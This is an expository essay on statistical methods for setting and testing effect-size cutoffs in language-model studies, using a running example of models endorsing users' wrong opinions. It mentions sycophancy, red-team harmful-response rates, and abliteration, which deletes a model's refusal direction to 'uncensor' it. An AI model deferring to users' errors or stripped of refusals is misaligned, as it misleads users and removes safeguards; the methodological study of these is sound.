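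Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, tried this with groups of 32 copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The copies judged claims about the climate, exchanged messages and judged again, for eight rounds. Each copy read only some of the others' messages. A copy that had accepted *r* senders accepted the next with probability e^(−α*r*), so a larger α meant fewer messages. Fukushima wanted to predict the value of α above which a group could not settle on the wrong answer.

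The prediction came from measurements on single copies. In 31,824 separate queries, Fukushima varied how many messages a copy received and how many of them supported the correct answer. The chance that it answered correctly was close to

σ(*h* + β_T *l* + β_F (*k* − *l*)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, *k* is the number of messages and *l* the number supporting the correct answer. The weights β_T and β_F give the pull of a correct and of an incorrect message, and both weaken as *k* grows. The remaining term, *h*, is the copy's leaning towards the correct answer before it has read anything.

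Fukushima used this rule and the distribution of messages to calculate what fraction of a group would be correct in the next round, given the fraction correct now. When copies read many messages, the group has two stable states, one mostly right and one mostly wrong, with a tipping point between them. As α rises, the tipping point moves towards the mostly wrong state until the two meet and vanish. Fukushima calculated that this happens at α = 0.435, where each copy reads about 6.4 of the other 31 on average. Before running any groups, Fukushima recorded the prediction as 0.435 ± 0.03 and defined the observed transition as the α at which groups that started with at most 8 correct copies ended in a wrong consensus less than 20% of the time.

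Over 1,414 runs, the prediction failed. The rate of wrong consensus fell from 98% at α = 0.20 to 75% at α = 1.00, the highest value tested, and never came near 20%. Fukushima traced the failure to *h*. The claims used for calibration had an average *h* of 0.94, equivalent to a 72% chance of a correct answer before any messages. The four claims that the groups discussed had *h* values from 0.16 to 0.55, equivalent to 54% to 63%. With each claim's own *h*, the same weights roughly reproduced the outcomes.

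The theory had given a precise number, but the criterion built around it had two faults. One was that the tolerance was too narrow for the theory's uncertainty. Other ways of simplifying the same measurements put the transition between 0.43 and 0.48, but the tolerance ended at 0.465. An observed value of 0.48 would therefore have counted as a failure, even though one version of the theory implied it.

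The other, worse fault was that 0.435 describes where groups end up after unlimited time, but the experiment stopped after eight rounds. When Fukushima simulated eight rounds under the original assumptions, the rate of wrong consensus was still 67% at α = 0.45 and dropped below 20% only at α = 0.63. The experiment would therefore have rejected the prediction even if every assumption behind it had been correct. The prediction did fail, since at α = 1.00 the simulation produced a wrong consensus in 0.1% of runs, while 75% of the groups in the experiment reached one. But a smaller discrepancy would have been impossible to interpret. Fukushima could have used the simulation to set the criterion, because it needed only the single-copy measurements and some generated networks.

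Fukushima had more success with a second model, Qwen3 8B, after measuring *h* separately for each claim. This time the predictions were about what share of a group must start out correct for the group to end up correct. Across 11 conditions that had a tipping point, the predicted and observed shares differed by 0.04 on average. Fukushima had recorded beforehand the rule for choosing the claims, but not these final predictions.

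The researcher studying wrong opinions has no comparable theory. An explanation such as "training on human ratings rewards agreement" implies that endorsement should rise, but not by how much.

### Borrowing a number from an earlier study

Researchers who replicate a study often find that the original paper never stated what result would refute its claim. Uri Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015) proposes a substitute cutoff, the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If the true effect is smaller than that, the original study had too few observations to detect it reliably, even if it reported an effect.

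Suppose an earlier study of wrong opinions used 100 questions, and the answers differed in 18% of pairs. Its standard error would be about 4.2 points. The cutoff is the effect that the study had 33% power to detect, which is about 1.52 standard errors, or 6.4 points. Simonsohn's rule is to collect 2.5 times the original sample, here 250 questions. If the opinion actually had no effect, the new study would have about an 80% chance of showing that the rise is below the cutoff.

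This works well for judging an earlier study, and it leaves the replicator little room to pick a convenient number. But the cutoff depends on the earlier study's sample size, regardless of whether the effect matters. If that study had used 50,000 questions, the cutoff would have been 0.3 points, even though the smallest effect worth caring about would have been the same.

Using the earlier study's estimate as the cutoff is much worse. Journals favour significant results, and in a small study only a large estimate can be significant, so published estimates tend to be too high. For this reason, Simonsohn (2013) warned replicators in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* against basing their sample sizes on published estimates.

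A researcher who runs her own pilot, a small trial run before the main study, doesn't rely on published estimates but can still select for large ones. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call this follow-up bias. Researchers use the pilot's estimate to calculate how large a sample the main study needs, and they go ahead only if that sample is feasible. Smaller estimates require larger samples, so the pilots that lead to a main study are disproportionately those that overestimated the effect.

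Suppose the opinion really raises endorsement by 3 points, and the researcher runs a pilot with 100 questions. She can run at most 500 questions in the main study, which would give 80% power only if the rise were at least about 5.3 points. She therefore goes ahead only if the pilot shows a rise of 6 points or more. About 28% of pilots do, and their average estimate is about 8 points. If she plans for 8 points, she will run 213 questions and believe she has 80% power. Her actual power to detect the 3-point rise is about 18%, and she would have needed about 1,560 questions to reach 80%.

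Pilots also mislead without any selection. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, imagine a 200-patient pilot in which 94% of the treated group and 90% of the others survive. The estimated benefit is 4 percentage points, but the standard error is also 4 points. If the true benefit is 1 point, the main study needs 16 times as many patients as the pilot suggests, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. They recommend starting from the effect on people for whom the treatment works as intended, then allowing for those it helps less or not at all. For a direct medical or social intervention, their default is to divide the initial figure by four.

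That may give a better guess at the size of an effect, but even if the researcher knew that the rise was exactly 3 points, she would still have to decide whether 3 points matter. If she had adopted the pilot's 8 points as her cutoff, a precise study showing a rise of 6 would have refuted a claim that deserved support by her own calculation of costs.

### Falling back on convention

The best-known conventions come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called differences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations small, medium and large. (Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.) A researcher can adopt one of these values as a cutoff without data or argument, and if she always uses 0.2, she at least cannot adjust the cutoff to suit her results.

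Cohen warned against applying his benchmarks mechanically. In a 1988 passage that Riesthuis and colleagues quote, he explained that what counts as a small or a large effect depends on the field and even on how a particular study is done. Lakens describes how people lost sight of such cautions. One author defended a rule of thumb for sample sizes by saying that the typical social science study has a medium effect, and cited Cohen for this, although Cohen had written that many effects in personality, social and clinical psychology were likely to be small. Other authors then shortened the rule to "about 50 observations".

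Researchers have since calculated separate benchmarks for different areas of psychology. These vary widely and are mostly lower than Cohen's, but they describe the effects researchers have published, and how common an effect is doesn't determine how much it matters. Gelman and colleagues add that the conventional sizes can be "wildly optimistic" where most improvements are incremental. The standard deviation also differs between language models, so the same *d* can correspond to different numbers of endorsed errors.

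### What researchers do in practice

Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, reviewed how psychologists choose cutoffs for minimum-effect tests, which ask whether an effect exceeds the cutoff instead of whether it exceeds zero. These researchers had more reason than most to think about the number, since the test cannot run without one. In 42 articles, Riesthuis and Cribbie found 60 distinct cutoffs, justified as follows:

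| Justification | Cutoffs |
|---|---|
| None given | 17 (29%) |
| Effect sizes found in earlier studies | 15 (25%) |
| Earlier research on which effects matter | 12 (20%) |
| Benchmarks such as Cohen's | 6 (10%) |
| The researchers' own opinion | 5 (8.5%) |
| Other, including expert consensus and small telescopes | 5 (8%) |

In an earlier review of equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter, justification was even rarer, with only 23 of 122 studies justifying their margin. Some psychologists also applied a single cutoff to many comparisons, in some cases 30, without showing that it made sense for each. Half of the 60 cutoffs came with a power analysis, but only 7 of those analyses were for the minimum-effect test itself. The rest risked samples too small for that test, because showing that an effect exceeds 5 points takes more data than showing that it exceeds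 zero.

Researchers set 44 of the cutoffs before the study and 6 afterwards. Riesthuis and Cribbie could not tell when the other 10 were set. They warn that someone who already knows the result may choose a smaller cutoff so that the effect exceeds it. In an equivalence test, the temptation is instead to choose a wider margin so that the effect fits inside it. The researcher with an estimate of 6 points could make a reasonable case for a cutoff of 2 or 10 by changing the value she puts on a tutor's time.

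## Units and variance: why one cutoff means different things for different models

A cutoff of 5 percentage points means one extra endorsed error for every 20 wrong opinions, for any model. A cutoff in standard deviations can require a different shift from each model, because Cohen's *d* divides the shift by the standard deviation of the model's answers.

Suppose she had asked for ratings on a 7-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true", and the user's opinion raised the average rating by 0.3 points. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 1.5, this shift would give *d* = 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. The same shift would give *d* = 1.0 for a model whose answers had a standard deviation of only 0.3. By Cohen's conventions, the effect would be small in people and large in the model. With a cutoff of *d* = 0.5, the average rating would have to move by 0.75 points in people to support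 the claim, but by only 0.15 points in the model.

### How much people's and models' answers vary

These numbers are realistic. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave the same short descriptions of people to human respondents and to eleven open models. One task used a seven-step answer scale from "should not come to Germany" to "family member". The standard deviation of answers to a given description was 1.42 for people, between 0.15 and 0.67 for the six models trained to follow instructions, and between 1.50 and 2.14 for the five base models, which lack that training.

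Dividing by very different standard deviations can reverse a comparison. Describing someone as an office worker instead of a person without a job raised people's ratings by 0.68 points and those of the instruction-trained Qwen3 14B by only 0.45. But the standard deviations were 1.42 for people and 0.15 for the model, so *d* is about 0.5 for people and 3.0 for the model. In another task, about inviting applicants to view a flat, the same model's standard deviation was 0.00 to two decimal places, so almost any shift would give an enormous *d*.

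The two standard deviations also measure different things. The one for people reflects disagreement between individuals, while the one for models reflects how much a single model's answers change when researchers give it the same prompt 200 times. A *d* of 0.5 therefore compares the shift with human disagreement in one case and with sampling randomness in the other.

Researchers met this problem when they began using models in place of survey respondents. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a 2024 result by Bisbee and colleagues, who had ChatGPT play real American respondents and answer questions about political groups. They then used its answers to plan a study of whether partisan hostility had grown. ChatGPT exaggerated the growth (12.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 7.8 among people), and its answers varied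 about half as much as people's. Because of these two errors, the study seemed to need only 33 respondents, when the human data showed it needed almost ten times as many.

Later work confirms that models' answers often vary less than people's, but by different amounts. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared models' predictions of individual people's answers with the real answers in four datasets. The typical standard deviation of the predictions was 63%, 58% and 49% of the human figure in three datasets, and 99% in the fourth. Training one model further on human answers raised its figure from 63% to 93%. No single correction would therefore convert a human *d* into one for models.

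*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) both review large replication efforts and report that effects also tend to be larger in models than in people. Low variance can explain part of this where the effects are standardised, but not all of it, because some models also show larger effects in raw units. In a hiring task by Weeber and colleagues, which used ratings from 1 to 5, a college degree raised people's ratings by 1.09 points and those of an instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B by 1.82.

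### Temperature and the mix of prompts

The researcher's settings also change the standard deviation. One of these is temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 1, the model picks words according to its own probabilities. Lower values favour more likely words, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one.

Suppose a model rates a statement 5 with probability 60% and 4 with probability 40% when the user has asserted it, and the other way round when the user has not. The average shifts by 0.2 points, the standard deviation is 0.49 and *d* is 0.41. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 69% and 31%, which raises the shift to 0.38 points and *d* to 0.83. At temperature 0 the model always answers 5 in one condition and 4 in the other, so the shift is a full point, the standard deviation is zero and *d* is infinite. The raw shift also depends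 on temperature, growing fivefold in this example, so a claim in any unit has to state the temperature.

*Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025) found that real models' answers varied more at a temperature of 0.5 than at 0, as expected. They also varied more when the prompt contained more information about the person the model was imitating. In every condition, they varied much less than people's answers.

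If the researcher pools answers to many questions, the standard deviation also depends on which questions she chose. Suppose the ratings for each question have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the average ratings of the different questions have a standard deviation of 1.2. The pooled standard deviation is √(0.3² + 1.2²), or about 1.24, so a shift of 0.3 points gives *d* = 0.24. If she chose more uniform questions, whose averages have a standard deviation of 0.4, the pooled standard deviation would be 0.5 and the same shift would give *d* = 0.6. With enough data, a cutoff of *d* = 0.5 would refute the claim on the varied questions and support it on the uniform ones, even though the model's ratings shifted by 0.3 points on both.

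### Ten answers to one question

A cutoff in raw units still needs an accurate standard error, and repeated sampling makes it easy to report one that is too small. Suppose the researcher writes only 50 questions and asks each one ten times with the user's opinion and ten times without, which again gives her 500 pairs. If the answers differ in 18% of pairs and endorsement rises by 6 points, the usual formula still gives a standard error of 1.9 points.

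That formula assumes 500 independent pairs, but the ten pairs from each question share its topic, wording and difficulty. If the model defers to the user once about the capital of Australia, it will probably do so most of the other nine times, and she learns little from those repetitions about how it treats other questions.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives as

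1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of observations per question and ρ is the correlation between observations from the same question. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. Her 500 pairs are then worth 500/5.5, or about 91 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √5.5 to 4.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from −2.6 to 14.6 instead of from 2.3 to 9.7. Asking each question 1,000 times would only raise the 91 to about 100. Asking 500 different questions once each takes no more requests than her ten rounds of 50 and keeps the standard error at 1.9.

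The correction can be large even when the correlation is modest. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, audited sycophancy by scoring 8,830 responses from eight variants of Google's Gemini to 350 prompts, or about 25 responses per prompt. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were 0.2, the design effect would be about 5.8, and the responses would carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. Confidence intervals computed without the correction would be about 2.4 times too narrow.

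The simplest remedy is to average the repetitions for each question and treat the 50 averages as the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this in a passage quoted in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values. Paraphrases of a question belong in the same average. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defines its unit as one prompt with all its paraphrases and all the answers to them, which reduces 195 rows to 75 units in one of its tests. Grouping mainly affects how much confidence an estimate deserves, and in that test it changed the estimate itself by less than 3%.

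The right unit depends on the claim. Lin calls the level at which a researcher draws her conclusion the unit of analysis. This is the question for a claim about how one model treats general-knowledge questions, and the model for a claim about models in general. With fewer than about five models, Lin advises describing the results without generalising. Even with 11 to 20 models, *GYROval* reports that tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% have a real rate of 8% to 12%.

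A rate can be impossible to interpret if the report leaves its unit unclear. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had led Claude 2, an early model, to produce a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic drew five for each prompt without reporting how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the share of harmful responses.

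### Near 0% and 100%

Rates close to 0% or 100% raise a further difficulty, because there the common units disagree about what counts as a large change. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two conditions. From the running example's starting rate of 24%, a rise of 5 points corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.29. At other starting rates the two cutoffs come apart:

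| Rate without the opinion | Odds ratio for a 5-point rise | Rise for an odds ratio of 1.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3 | 0.3 points |
| 24% | 1.29 | 5 points |
| 50% | 1.22 | 6.4 points |
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.1 points |
| 99% | impossible | 0.2 points |

A model whose error rate doubles from 1% to 2% fails the 5-point cutoff but easily passes the other. A model that starts at 99% cannot rise 5 points, so a percentage-point cutoff would refute the claim regardless of how the user's opinion affected the model.

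Researchers with access to a model's internal probabilities can also measure the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the wrong answer. This detects changes that users never see. If the probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, its logarithm increases by 2.3, but at temperature 0 every answer stays the same. A rise from 49% to 51% can reverse the answer while adding only 0.04. A rise from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.009, though it cuts the chance of a different answer to a tenth.

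The right unit depends on the researcher's reason for her cutoff. She based hers on the cost of correcting errors the model endorses, which depends on how many there are, so she needs percentage points. Someone who wants to know whether an opinion affects a model's internal preferences at all could justify using odds or log-probabilities, but the result would show little about the answers people get.

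The choice of metric can also affect whether improvement looks sudden or steady. Researchers had reported that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, with scores staying near zero up to a certain size and then climbing steeply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a five-digit answer to a multiplication problem is marked correct only when every digit is right, and the model gets each digit right independently, then 50% accuracy per digit gives a score of 3%, 70% gives 17%, and 90% gives 59%. Measures that gave partial credit mostly showed steady improvement.

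Du and colleagues replied in 2024 that on some tasks models stay at chance level until their error in predicting text falls below a threshold, and that this holds for smooth measures too. The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters, since someone who needs the product of two numbers has no use for an answer with only four of its five digits correct. Even so, a cutoff of 10 points on that score treats equal gains in accuracy per digit differently. An increase from 70% to 90% passes it by a wide margin, while an increase from 30% to 50% adds only 3 points to the score and fails.

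### A cutoff that almost no answer reached

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, preregistered a cutoff that turned out to lie outside the range of nearly all the answers. Abliteration makes a model "uncensored" by deleting the internal direction associated with refusal from its weights. The study tested whether this changes anything else. Each model played a fund's research director. It read analysts' briefs and a debate about a stock, bet on whether the price would rise or fall, and stated its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

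The study used Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, each in its original and abliterated versions. Each version judged 60 Warsaw stocks five times for each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four versions. No version refused, so abliteration had no refusals to remove. Because decisions within a week might be correlated, Fafuła treated the week as the independent unit, which gave 18 units for computing confidence intervals.

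One preregistered prediction was that abliterated models would bet on a rise more often. They did, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 in Qwen (5.0 to 9.7).

Fafuła also predicted that abliteration would reduce the share of low-confidence decisions, defined as those with a stated confidence of 0.45 or less. Such decisions made up at most 0.2% of the total in each of the four versions. Gemma made none before or after abliteration. In Qwen the share fell by 0.15 percentage points (interval −0.24 to −0.06), or about 8 decisions in 5,400. Qwen would have counted as a success under a rule that required only a difference from zero in the predicted direction, but Fafuła called the change negligible and the prediction unconfirmed.

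After seeing the data, Fafuła tried a cutoff of 0.60. At that cutoff, Gemma's share of low-confidence decisions rose from 16% to 30% with abliteration, the opposite of the prediction. Qwen still had almost no decisions below 0.60, so even the new cutoff could measure a change in only one of the two models. Fafuła reported both results and labelled the later one exploratory. Average confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen, so Gemma's loss of confidence looks large when measured by the share of decisions below 0.60 but tiny when measured by the mean.

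Other measures in the study showed the same pattern. The models also had to write a sentence expressing doubt about their own decision, and Fafuła predicted that abliteration would reduce the language of doubt, but did not fix the list of words beforehand. Words such as "risk" and "uncertainty" fell by 0.95 per 100 words in Gemma, but adding words such as "although" to the list turned this into a rise of 0.43. In Qwen both counts fell. The models also chose how many weeks their bet should run. The share of one-week bets fell by 0.24 points in Gemma, from nearly 100%, and by 42 points in Qwen, from about 95%. The difference is much smaller when measured in odds, which fell roughly threefold in Gemma and about fifteenfold in Qwen.

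### Learning the scale before setting the cutoff

An earlier pilot had suggested that abliteration removes low-confidence decisions, but its two versions of the model had been compressed with different tools, and the clean copies behaved differently. Running only the original models on data from the weeks before the study began would have shown Fafuła that almost no decisions had confidence below 0.45, so that share had no room to shrink. Because this run would have included no abliterated models, it would not have revealed the effect of abliteration.

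The researcher studying wrong opinions can check her baseline in the same way. She asks the model 200 questions that she won't use in the test, without including any user's opinion. If the model endorses the wrong answer on about 24% of them, the rate has room to rise by 5 points. She also asks each question several times to see how much the answers vary by chance at her chosen temperature. Lin likewise advises basing assumptions about variance on trial runs with models rather than on human studies.

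She can't learn from the baseline how often answers will differ between her two conditions, and the standard error depends on that rate. She can instead simulate results under several assumed rates. If the answers differ in 10% of 500 pairs and the observed rise is zero, the 95% interval reaches up to 2.8 points. At 30% it reaches 4.8, which still refutes a claim of at least 5. At 40% it reaches 5.5, so even a result of zero would not refute the claim. At that rate, she would need more than 600 questions for a result of zero to refute it, and she can learn this before seeing any answers from the real comparison.

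The researcher should then write the cutoff in raw units. *Benchmarks*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, recommends translating standardised effects into raw units to judge their practical importance, and describes raw effects as more robust. If the only cutoff she can defend is *d* = 0.2, from research on people, she can convert it once, using the human standard deviation of 1.5, and put 0.3 points in the plan, so that every model has to move by the same distance.

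Researchers standardise partly because raw units make it harder to compare scales of different lengths. Dividing a shift by the length of its scale also solves this problem, and the result doesn't depend on the variance. A shift of 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is 5% of the scale's length, as is a shift of half a point on an 11-point scale. Ahn and colleagues put all their answers on a scale from 0 to 100 for this purpose.

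If she tests several models, some may start so close to 100% that they cannot rise by 5 points. She can decide in advance to count any model with a baseline above 90% as untestable on these questions, so that she doesn't mistake a lack of room to rise for a refutation.

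## Testing a result against the cutoff

The researcher's estimate of 6 points is above her cutoff of 5, but its standard error is 1.9 points. Calling the claim supported without considering the standard error is the most common mistake in using a cutoff.

### Comparing only the estimate

If the user's opinion really raises endorsement by exactly 5 points, her estimate is about as likely to fall above 5 as below it. A rule based only on the estimate then returns "supported" about half the time, however many questions she asks. With 50,000 questions, the estimates would be much closer to 5, but about half would still be above it.

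Using more questions makes the test more reliable when the true rise is not close to the cutoff. If the true rise is 3 points, the estimate reaches the 5-point cutoff in about 14% of studies with 500 questions and in 2% of studies with 2,000. But the rule sets no minimum sample size, so a small study can meet the cutoff by chance. With 50 questions, the estimate would reach 5 points about 20% of the time even if the opinion had no effect.

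A difference measured on a small sample can exceed the cutoff and then fall below it with more data, as happened after a pilot in Zhou (2026), *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. Zhou studied the tail index, which describes how quickly replies become rarer as toxicity increases, and set 0.10 as the smallest difference worth reporting. The pilot ran one model with and without random noise in its inputs, on 2,000 prompts each. Only the most toxic 5% of replies count towards the index, which left 100 per condition. The two indices differed by 0.28, nearly three times the cutoff. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou never treated the pilot as a finding, because the study's plan required at least 500 extreme replies per condition.

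The plan's full rule for comparing two models required the estimated difference to exceed 0.10 and the 95% intervals of the two models' indices not to overlap. Zhou tested this rule on simulated data with known tail indices. With the planned sample of about 1,570 extreme replies per model, a true difference of 0.10 passed only about 46% of the time, and the pass rate reached 80% only when the true difference was near 0.15. Each percentage comes from 80 simulated trials, so the 46% could be off by about 11 points either way. The planned sample size came from a formula for distinguishing a difference of 0.10 from zero with 80% power. But the rule also required the estimate to exceed 0.10, and no sample size makes that likely when the true difference is 0.10.

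Whether the rule is conservative at the cutoff, as Zhou says it is meant to be, depends on the claim. For a claim that the difference is at least 0.10, the rule misses more than half of the borderline cases where the claim is true. For a claim that the difference is larger than 0.10, the rule is far too lenient, because a test with the usual false-alarm rate would pass a difference of exactly 0.10 only 5% of the time.

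In the main study, only one of six pairs of models was similar enough in average and extreme toxicity for the comparison Zhou had planned. That pair's tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the cutoff, so under the plan, the hypothesis was to be dropped. Zhou cautions that this means only that the study detected no difference as large as the cutoff. The evidence was weaker than this caution suggests. For this comparison, Zhou had switched to the most toxic 1% of replies, which left about 300 per model, fewer than the plan's minimum of 500. Combining the two models' intervals gives a range for the difference of roughly −0.06 to 0.25. With intervals that wide, a true difference of 0.15 would have passed the test only about one time in five.

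### Testing against 5 instead of 0

The researcher can avoid these problems by testing her result against the cutoff. Her estimate of 6 points is 3.2 standard errors above zero, which is significant in an ordinary test (p ≈ 0.001). A minimum-effect test instead measures how surprising that estimate would be if the true rise were 5 points. It would not be surprising, because 6 is only half a standard error above 5 (p ≈ 0.30).

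She can read the same answer from a confidence interval. A one-sided test at the 5% level succeeds when the whole 90% interval lies beyond the cutoff, because a 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end. Her 90% interval runs from 2.9 to 9.1 points. Her 95% interval, from 2.3 to 9.7, corresponds to a stricter test with a 2.5% false-alarm rate in each direction. Both intervals exclude zero and contain 5.

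To refute the claim, she tests in the other direction and asks whether the result is surprisingly low for a true rise of 5. This is half of an equivalence test. The full procedure, described in *Equivalence Tests*, shows equivalence only if the result is surprisingly high for the lower end of a margin around zero and surprisingly low for the upper end. *Introduction to Equivalence Testing with TOSTER*, a software guide, notes that someone who follows this procedure at the 5% level will wrongly declare an effect negligible no more than 5% of the time in the long run. An engineer who claims that two models perform equally well needs both tests, because either model might be better. The researcher needs only the upper test, because a large fall in endorsement would also refute her claim.

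Her rule now has three verdicts. The result supports the claim if the whole 90% interval lies above 5 points, refutes it if the whole interval lies below 5, and is inconclusive if the interval contains 5. With 500 pairs, an estimate must be above about 8.1 to support the claim and below about 1.9 to refute it. Assuming the answers differ in 18% of pairs, the table shows how often she would reach each verdict and how often the estimate alone would be at least 5 points.

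| True rise | Estimate reaches 5 | Supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.4% | 0% | 84% | 16% |
| 2 points | 6% | 0% | 48% | 52% |
| 5 points | 50% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 8 points | 95% | 49% | 0% | 51% |
| 10 points | 99.7% | 85% | 0% | 15% |

If the true rise is 8 points, the interval rule lets her confirm it only about half the time, while judging by the estimate alone would give her the right answer in 95% of studies. But with the interval rule she rarely reaches a wrong verdict, whatever the true rise is, and when the true rise is at the cutoff, she nearly always reports that she can't tell.

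Her actual result is inconclusive, since the true rise could easily be 3 points or 9.

The opposite mistake is to treat a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. If she had asked only 50 questions and again found a rise of 6 points, the 95% interval would have run from −5.6 to 17.6. The difference would not be significant on an ordinary test, and she might announce that the model resists its users' opinions, even though a rise of 15 points would fit her data. Zhou guarded against this by planning to accept two models as equally toxic on average only if the whole interval for the difference between them fell inside a margin fixed in advance.

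### Significant effects that are too small

With enough data, an effect can differ clearly from zero and still fall short of the cutoff. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) studied several judgment biases in language models and whether a model's answers improve when it gives five weighted estimates instead of one. Jhang's plan set a smallest effect of interest for every measure (5 percentage points for measures on a probability scale) and listed 45 tests across five model configurations.

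In twelve of the 45 tests, the estimate differed significantly from zero. Eleven of these results remained significant after Jhang replaced missing answers with the worst possible values. In ten of those eleven, the estimate was smaller than the smallest effect of interest.

Only the eleventh effect was clearly large enough to matter. It passed what amounts to a minimum-effect test, since Jhang's strongest verdict required the end of the interval nearest zero to lie beyond the registered value. The model, gpt-oss-120b, read about an everyday situation and what happened next, then said how likely that outcome was. Since the outcome had already happened, Jhang counted any answer below 100% as an error. Asking for five estimates made the answers worse, increasing the average error by 10.7 points, with an interval from 7.6 to 13.8.

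The ten smaller effects are not all negligible. On the same task, five estimates reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 7.4. Like the researcher's result, this one is inconclusive about a 5-point cutoff, although its estimate is below the cutoff rather than above it. Jhang warns that the study does not establish equivalence.

The twelfth test shows that an effect can differ significantly from zero and still be smaller than the cutoff. It measured hindsight, meaning how far learning an outcome changes a model's account of what it would have predicted. In Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low setting, five estimates shifted this measure by 1.6 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 3.2. The whole interval lies above zero but below 5, so the result would refute a claim that the shift is at least 5 points. One of the 90 items lacked usable answers. When Jhang filled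 it in with worst-case values, the interval became −0.8 to 3.2, so the difference from zero was no longer significant, but the interval still lay entirely below 5.

### How many pairs a verdict takes

The number of pairs she needs depends on how far the true rise is from the cutoff. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, it is approximately

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (*d* − δ²) / (δ − *c*)²,

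where *d* is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ, δ is the true rise and *c* is the cutoff. The value 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.842 sets the power.

If the true rise is 8 points, she needs about 1,190 pairs (6.18 × 0.1736/0.03²) to show that it exceeds 5, but only about 170 to show that it exceeds zero. If she uses the 95% interval, she needs about 1,510 pairs to show that the rise exceeds 5.

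The number of pairs needed grows quickly as the true rise approaches the cutoff. A true rise of 6 points would take about 10,900 pairs to confirm, and no number of pairs would reliably settle a true rise of exactly 5. If the opinion has no effect, about 450 pairs would give her 80% power to refute the claim. Her 500 pairs were therefore a reasonable sample for refuting the claim in that case, but a poor one for confirming it unless the true rise was about 9.6 points or more. These figures assume a different question in each pair.

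*Chapter 11 Equivalence tests and sample size*, from an online statistics course, recommends calculating the sample sizes for an ordinary test and an equivalence test before collecting data, because the equivalence test can need a much larger sample. This advice is easy to follow with a language model, where another thousand questions may cost a few dollars. If a researcher runs 500 questions, gets an inconclusive result, then doubles the sample and tests again at the same 5% level, the chance that a true rise of exactly 5 points is judged "supported" increases from 5% to about 8%. She should either run the full sample at once or plan the second test in advance with stricter thresholds.

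### An audit of claims that nothing much was lost

Companies and researchers often compress language models by storing their internal numbers with fewer bits, which makes the models cheaper to run. They then report that the compressed version performs about as well as the original. This is an equivalence claim, so it needs a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 17 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. One was excluded because its source did not contain the sentence Singh had recorded as a quotation.

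None of the remaining 16 sources stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words, such as "negligible", and six reported a measured number, such as the share of the original score that the compressed model kept. No source released the model's per-question results for the tasks its claim was about, although three did so for other tasks. Outsiders therefore could not run the equivalence test themselves.

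They would need those results because the overall score doesn't show changes that cancel out. Singh compared two versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B, one compressed with GPTQ and the other with AWQ, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. They scored 74.28% and 73.70%, a difference of 0.58 points. But 9.12% of the problems went from right to wrong between the first version and the second, and 8.54% went from wrong to right. Singh calls the sum, 17.66%, churn. Churn is the same measure as the share of pairs with different answers in the researcher's study, and it determines the standard error in the same way.

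Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median churn was 12% and the median change in score was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, yet in 128 of these the models got different questions right. The most extreme case was a test of 198 geography questions, on which compression made 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right.

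With a margin of 2 points, Singh could show neither equivalence nor a significant difference in 1,207 of these comparisons, or 71%, partly because many of them cover just one subject from a larger benchmark. Singh could show equivalence in 121 and a significant difference in 390. These counts imply that 11 comparisons showed both, with a difference that was statistically significant but smaller than 2 points.

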